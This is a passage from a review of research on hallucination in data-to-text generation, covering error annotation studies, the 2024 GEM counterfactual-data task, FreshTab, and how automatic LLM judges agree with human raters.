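On every kind of data, the small model trained on a large model's texts made at most about half as many errors as the same model without extra training. Training it directly on WebNLG instead reduced errors only a little for Wikidata and weather, and tripled them in hockey reports.

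The comparison with the large model is less reliable. The small model appears to match it, averaging 0.77 errors per text against 0.79, and to beat it on three of the five kinds of data. But the researchers chose the 60 inputs mainly by looking for texts in which the large model had made errors, so that the sample would contain all four types of error. This selection makes the large model look worse than it is. When GPT-5.1 judged the texts for all 100 inputs of each kind, the large model did slightly better than the small one on four of the five.

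These figures are not ordinary error rates, because they come from inputs that had already caused problems, with only 12 of each kind. The annotators' counts show that two of the four systems did worst on weather, although the paper reports this for all four. The large model did worst on health charts, and the small model trained on WebNLG did worst on hockey.

A breakdown by error type would have been useful, though perhaps not very reliable. Krippendorff's alpha for the number of errors in a text was 0.58 overall, 0.55 for contradictions and 0.53 for unsupported statements. For misleading statements it was 0.03, so even three specialists in the field barely agreed on which texts misled the reader.

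### Data that are false or invented

All of these studies used real data, so a model that relied on its memory could often be right by luck. The organisers of a 2024 competition altered the facts to remove that advantage. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports the human ratings of the English and Spanish entries. GEM is a long-running project on evaluating generated text.

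Each input had between two and seven facts and came in three versions. The factual version might give Barack Obama's birth year as 1961. The counterfactual version swapped in another entity of the same kind, giving Lady Gaga the birth year 1961. In the fictional version, a language model invented the names and values, such as a Wonyer Lator born in 4397. The instructions stressed that only the input counted, not whether it was true, so a text that gave Lady Gaga's real birth year, 1986, would contradict the counterfactual input.

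Raters scored each text from 1 to 7 on "No-Additions", meaning that the text contains only information from the source table, and on "No-Omissions", grammar and fluency. At least two people rated each text. Agreement on additions was fairly good, with an alpha of 0.67 in English and 0.85 in Spanish. The table gives the English scores for additions, where a higher score means a more faithful text.

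| System (2024) | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SaarLST | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

Every system scored lower on counterfactual data, but RDFpyrealb lost only 0.08 points, while the others lost between 0.28 and 0.57. RDFpyrealb is the only system that works entirely by hand-written rules, so it has no stored facts about Lady Gaga that could lead it to correct her birth year. Its small drop also suggests that raters did not mark texts down for saying false things about real people, since that should have lowered RDFpyrealb's score as much as the others'.

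The other scores make it unclear whether the language models were drawing on what they knew about the real world. The same five systems also lost between 0.23 and 0.57 points for grammar on counterfactual data, and replacing a false birth year with the real one is not a grammatical mistake. The swapped facts may simply have led to awkward sentences, which raters then marked down on every criterion. The results on fictional data are also inconclusive. With invented names there is nothing to remember, and SaarLST recovered most of its score, but DipInfo-UniTo and OSU-CompLing scored even lower than on counterfactual data.

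The Spanish ratings cover only three systems. All three lost between 0.28 and 0.48 points for additions on counterfactual data. None was purely rule-based, however, so the Spanish results lack the check that RDFpyrealb provides in English.

The GEM scores cannot separate contradictions from inventions. A wrong year should lower both the score for additions and the score for omissions, because it adds a false value and leaves out the right one, whereas an invented prize should lower only the score for additions. Comparing the two scores could in principle tell the errors apart, but the raters' rankings of the English systems on the two scores were almost identical (a correlation of 0.94), so there is little difference to interpret.

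### Human writers rated again

The GEM raters also scored 180 human-written reference texts from WebNLG, mixed in with the systems' texts for the same factual data. The references got 5.05 for additions. Five of the seven systems scored significantly higher, from 5.41 to 5.82, and the other two got 4.85, which was not significantly different from the references' score.

This result is surprising for WebNLG, which the cross-domain study used as training data because its texts match their facts. It also reverses the results of earlier WebNLG competitions, where human texts came first or, occasionally, second. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that raters judge each text relative to the best ones they see, so the same human sentences look worse beside the output of newer systems.

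Poor style doesn't seem to explain the references' low score. They ranked near the bottom for grammar and fluency, but RDFpyrealb ranked below them on both and still did better on additions, with 5.41. Some of the human writers probably did add information. Eisenstadt and Elhadad had already found implied facts and outside knowledge in many WebNLG texts, and a rater who takes "ONLY information from the table" literally would mark those texts down.

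### What the counts leave open about causes

A count of errors shows what is wrong with a text but seldom what caused it, and Kasner and Dušek put the causes of hallucination outside the scope of their paper. The distinction between contradicted and unsupported statements reveals little about causes, because it depends on the table as well as on the model. Suppose a model writes from memory that Lady Gaga was born in 1986. Although the model does the same thing in each case, the statement is contradicted if the table has 1961, unsupported if the table has no birth year, and supported if the table has 1986, in which case annotators will not notice a problem.

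The "unsupported" label can also cover errors with unrelated causes. "Popular" may come from a pattern in the training texts, "produced in Finland" from the model's association of Nokia with Finland, and "no outdoor seating" from misreading a null value. RAGTruth's separate tag for null values is unusual because it links an error to something specific in the input.

Some errors have causes outside the model. In early tests, Kasner and Dušek found that models guessed the unit when the data lacked one, which could turn metres per second into kilometres per hour. When the prompt included a sample text, the models copied names from it into texts about other subjects. Kasner and Dušek also fixed faults in their own software, including one that cut off part of the input. An annotator who compared the text with the full table would have blamed the model for all of these errors.

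Researchers found these faults by changing the input or reading the output closely. Changing the training texts gives similar evidence about a model's habits, but it usually changes more than one thing at once. After the large Qwen3 model was trained on WebNLG, its hockey reports shrank from an average of 75 tokens to 40, and the number of unsupported statements GPT-5.1 counted fell from 0.54 per report to 0.01. Shorter reports have less room for additions, but cutting the length by about half would hardly remove nearly all of them.

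## How automatic judges compare with human raters

Automatic judges are language models that receive a table, a text and a set of rating instructions. The cross-domain study used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in this way to count errors. The main advantage of automatic judges is that they are cheaper than human raters. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, marking the errors in 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowd workers and $3.60 with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025. The model was also faster, taking 22 seconds per text compared with 129 for the workers.

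### Turning rating instructions into a prompt

Researchers get a grade from a language model by giving it a prompt with the table, the text, the criterion and the scale, and the model replies with a number. To get spans, they ask the model to list the errors. Kasner and Dušek had GPT-4 give, for each error, a reason, the exact words that were wrong and the number of one of their four categories, in that order. For Text 4 about The Long Field, a correct entry would contain the reason "the table has 2014", the words "2016" and the number for "incorrect".

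A program then searches the text for the quoted words. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares this method with two others, in which the model either copies out the whole text with tags around the errors or gives the position of each error as a number. Language models count characters poorly, so the positions are often guesses. When models copy text, they tend to correct it, including its false statements. If a judge quotes Text 4 as "It came out in 2014", it may well have found the error, but the program will not find those words in the text. If the quoted words occur twice, the program also can't tell which occurrence the judge was quoting.

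These failures can be uncommon. In Kasner and Dušek's study, the search failed for 137 of 6,927 marked errors, or 2 per cent. Semin and colleagues prevent miscopying by letting the model quote only consecutive words from the text. In their tests, which did not include data-to-text generation, tagging was the most reliable method, but quoting was competitive and needed less output.

Automatic judges and human raters seldom get exactly the same task. For example, Kasner and Dušek gave GPT-4 the raw data instead of the tables and charts their human annotators used. They also instructed GPT-4 not to be too strict about rounded or shortened facts.

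Researchers can compare the results by correlating the number of errors that a judge and a person mark in each text, or by measuring how far the marked words overlap. The usual overlap score is an F1 based on characters. Suppose a rater marks "It came out in 2016" and the judge marks only "2016". Everything the judge marked is also in the rater's span, so precision is 1, but it makes up only 4 of the rater's 19 characters, so recall is 0.21:

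F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.21 / (1 + 0.21) = 0.35

A score of 0.35 looks poor, although both found the same mistake.

Detailed instructions help automatic judges as well as people. When *LLMs as Span Annotators* left the detailed guidelines out of the prompt, overlap with the researchers' annotations fell from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Leaving out the request to give a reason made little difference.

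### Comparisons from 2024

Kasner and Dušek correlated the errors GPT-4 marked with those their crowd workers marked, treating each error category separately. The correlation was 0.26 for individual words, 0.52 for the number of errors in each text and 0.93 for the averages in each domain. Two human annotators agreed somewhat better on words and about equally well on texts. GPT-4 and the crowd each marked about a fifth of all words as errors, but agreed on only about 6 per cent.

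GPT-4's correlation of 0.93 by domain is weak evidence of its skill, because the domains differed so much in their error counts. Llama 3, a weaker model, reached 0.92 by domain, although its correlation by word was only 0.09.

GPT-4 put the four models in the same order as the crowd did on total errors, but it reported a different mix of errors.

| Model (2023) | Contradicted per text: people | Contradicted per text: GPT-4 | Unsupported per text: people | Unsupported per text: GPT-4 |
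| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 1.57 | 2.79 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 2.03 | 3.23 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Zephyr | 1.44 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | 1.76 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

For every model, GPT-4 reported more contradictions and fewer unsupported statements than people did. It may have found contradictions that hurried workers missed, it may have raised false alarms, or it may have labelled unsupported statements as contradictions. The averages are consistent with any of these explanations.

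Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Automated Evaluation for Long-form Table Question Answering*, tested judges that give grades. Eight trained students graded 2,988 answers to questions about Wikipedia tables, scoring faithfulness from 1 to 5. The correlation between GPT-4o's faithfulness grades and the students' was 0.63 on a dataset of short answers and 0.47 on one with paragraph-length answers. For TAPAS, an older kind of model that decides whether a table entails a statement, the correlations were only 0.01 and 0.08. TAPAS had been trained for this task on TabFact, which has no label for statements that the table neither supports nor contradicts.

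GPT-4o also graded how comprehensive the answers were. Those grades matched the students' *faithfulness* grades better (0.65) than its own faithfulness grades did (0.49). Its grades may therefore have reflected a general impression of each answer more than the criterion in the prompt.

### FreshTab

Onderková and colleagues designed FreshTab to test language models on tables that could not have been in their training data. It finds Wikipedia pages that are new or cover events after a chosen date, and takes one table from each. The 2025 study used English tables from February to May of that year. One set of 100 had the same mix of subjects as an older benchmark, LoTNLG, with nearly three quarters of the tables about sport. Another set of 200 was evenly divided among sport, politics, culture and other subjects.

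For each of the three sets, crowd workers checked claims that four language models had written about 50 tables. Each model wrote five claims per table, for a total of 1,000 claims per set. The workers marked errors with the same four labels as Kasner and Dušek's annotators. For each table, they also saw one claim that belonged to a different table, and the researchers replaced workers who did not respond to it sensibly.

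Three automatic measures scored the same sets. TAPAS and TAPEX, both trained to recognise entailment from tables, give the share of claims that the table entails. The third was Llama 3.3 70B, used as a judge with a prompt as close as possible to the workers' instructions. The Llama judge's correlation with the workers' ratings was 0.53, compared with 0.12 for TAPAS and 0.11 for TAPEX.

The two trained metrics would also have led researchers to a different conclusion about new tables. The next table covers the four models whose claims people checked. Its metric scores are averages from an experiment in which each model had to write a given type of claim, such as a comparison or a count.

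| Measure | Older tables | New tables, same subjects | New tables, balanced subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAPAS: claims entailed | 87% | 78% | 77% |
| TAPEX: claims entailed | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| People: all errors | 539 | 444 | 480 |
| People: contradicted | 300 | 226 | 269 |
| People: unsupported | 69 | 71 | 55 |

The models' TAPAS scores were much lower on new tables, which they could not have memorised, than on the older ones. Their TAPEX scores fell less. The TAPEX drop was not statistically significant for any model on the new set that kept the older tables' sport-heavy mix of subjects, but it was significant for four of the six models on the new set with a balanced mix. Human raters found fewer errors in text generated from either new set than in text from the older tables, though they found more with the balanced set than with the sport-heavy one.

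Onderková and colleagues attribute the lower error count on new tables partly to simpler claims. On the older tables, models followed familiar patterns and wrote claims such as "3 episodes have ratings above 16%", which require counting. On new tables, they wrote safer claims such as "France is in qualifying group D." In the human counts, contradictions fell by a quarter on new tables with the same subjects, while unsupported statements hardly changed. This fits the explanation, because a model that avoids calculation will make fewer calculation mistakes but can still add facts the table doesn't support.

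The type of claim probably also explains much of the fall in the metrics. The types assigned for the older tables came from human-written texts, but software drew those for the new tables at random. That probably produced more negative claims, which TAPEX often rejects. It accepted 59 per cent of Llama's negative claims about the new tables with the same subjects, against 91 per cent of its simple ones. In a second experiment, where models could choose the types themselves, the average scores of the same four models on these tables fell by less than one point on both metrics.

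The researchers also tried other judges on the older tables. Gemma 3 agreed best with people overall, but largely because of claims it had written itself, where the correlation was 0.82. On other models' claims, it was between 0.43 and 0.61. Llama 3.3's correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.61, with no such advantage on its own claims. The researchers treat Gemma's pattern as self-bias, although a judge that was lenient towards its own claims would normally agree with people less about them.

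A correlation of 0.53 is still only moderate. The judge's results account for about 28 per cent of the variation in the workers' results.

### Contradictions and unsupported statements

An automatic judge can be good at finding errors but bad at classifying them. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* compares error counts by GPT-5.1 and three of the researchers for texts from the same four systems. The correlation between their average total error counts for each system ranged from 0.73 for ice hockey to 0.94 for phones and weather. Correlations for individual error types varied more. For contradictions, the correlation was almost 1 for phones but −0.18 for Wikidata entities, where contradictions were rare. For unsupported statements, it ranged from 0.40 for Wikidata to 0.99 for hockey.

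Each of these correlations is based on only four systems, so even 0.94 is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The paper concludes that GPT-5.1 reliably reproduces human rankings of systems. That is plausible for the total number of errors, but the evidence is too weak to support the same conclusion for each type of error.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same prompt, so differences in prompting don't explain their disagreements. The next table shows how many errors each model marked in the 240 texts that people had annotated.

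| Label | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicted | 284 | 371 |
| Unsupported | 80 | 25 |
| Misleading | 35 | 95 |
| Other | 53 | 75 |

GPT-5.1 marked more than three times as many unsupported statements as Gemini. In the weather forecasts, GPT-5.1 marked 20 statements as unsupported and 7 as misleading, while Gemini marked 1 as unsupported and 57 as misleading. The two judges may have labelled some of the same sentences differently, or they may have flagged different sentences.

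Over a larger set of texts from 14 systems, the correlation between the judges' counts per text was 0.68 for contradictions and 0.26 for unsupported statements. The paper describes these as averages over the five kinds of data, but its separate figures for unsupported statements average 0.46, ranging from 0.17 for weather to 0.75 for Wikidata. Either way, the judges agreed less about unsupported statements than about contradictions. They agreed much better on which systems produced more unsupported statements (0.83), so it is safer to use one judge to compare two systems than to report that judge's count as a system's error rate.

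Other detectors have the opposite weakness. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) trained a small model that finds unsupported words without generating text. The method hides one word of the output at a time and searches the source for a word that fits the gap. If nothing fits well enough, it marks the hidden word as a hallucination.

The method was tested on RAGTruth, which has four types of conflict and baseless information. Recall here is the share of the characters marked by annotators that the method also marked.

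| Type of error | Recall |
| --- | --- |
| Evident baseless information | 75.8% |
| Subtle baseless information | 82.9% |
| Evident conflict | 15.8% |
| Subtle conflict | 18.3% |

The method missed more than four fifths of the contradicted text. Yamada and Arase suggest this is because a contradiction closely resembles the passage it contradicts. In one example, the source describes an association that *opposes* certain laws, but the output says it *urged* them. The method accepted "urged" because the surrounding words closely matched the source. An invented detail has no similar passage in the source, so it is easier to detect.

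Subtle inventions were not necessarily easier to find than evident ones. Most of the subtle ones were in answers to questions, where the method found around 90 per cent of both types. In news summaries, it found 50 per cent of the evident inventions and only 38 per cent of the subtle ones.

All of this evidence comes from question answering and summaries, not tables. Yamada and Arase left out RAGTruth's restaurant descriptions because their structured input differs from ordinary prose. A table might make the problem worse, since a wrong year in a text about The Long Field would resemble the right one in the table, but these results don't test that. They also provide little evidence about prompted judges, which work differently. In 2024, GPT-4 reported more contradictions than people did, whereas this method finds very few.

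### When judges and raters disagree

A low correlation with human raters counts against an automatic judge only if the raters are right. *LLMs as Span Annotators* compared six models with crowd workers on 1,200 texts, including weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, and then tested whether the workers were right. The workers had passed a qualifying test and chose among six labels.

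| Judge (2024 and early 2025) | Correlation of error counts | Overlap, same label | Overlap, any label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| o3-mini | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The three best judges mostly agreed with the workers as well as the workers agreed with each other. Much of the disagreement was about labels. When labels did not have to match, Llama 3.3's overlap with the workers doubled, and even o3-mini's rose by more than a third.

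The researchers then examined 108 of the judges' marks, without knowing which model had made each one, and 108 of the workers' marks.

| Verdict | Judges' marks | Workers' marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 52 | 49 |
| Partly correct | 14 | 4 |
| Real error, wrong label | 13 | 17 |
| Incorrect | 26 | 31 |
| Undecidable | 3 | 7 |

On average, the judges were wrong about as often as the workers, but the models differed widely. Of the 18 marks sampled from each model, 10 were simply incorrect for GPT-4o, 8 for Llama 3.3, one each for Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, and none for o3-mini. The researchers took the same number of each judge's marks from every category, so these figures give rare labels as much weight as common ones and are not ordinary error rates. They also exclude errors the judges missed.

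Even the judges' correct marks had an overlap of only 24 per cent with the workers' marks, or 51 per cent ignoring the label. A better judge could therefore get a lower score when measured against the workers' marks, because it found errors the workers had missed.

Some of the judges' mistakes, such as treating a rounded value as misleading, came from gaps in the instructions. Others were misreadings, as when a judge claimed that the data had no wind speeds when it did. GPT-4o sometimes marked a phrase as an error but explained in the same entry that it was correct. The paper recommends checking a judge against an expert-annotated sample before relying on it for a new task. It also suggests having the model mark errors first and people correct its marks.
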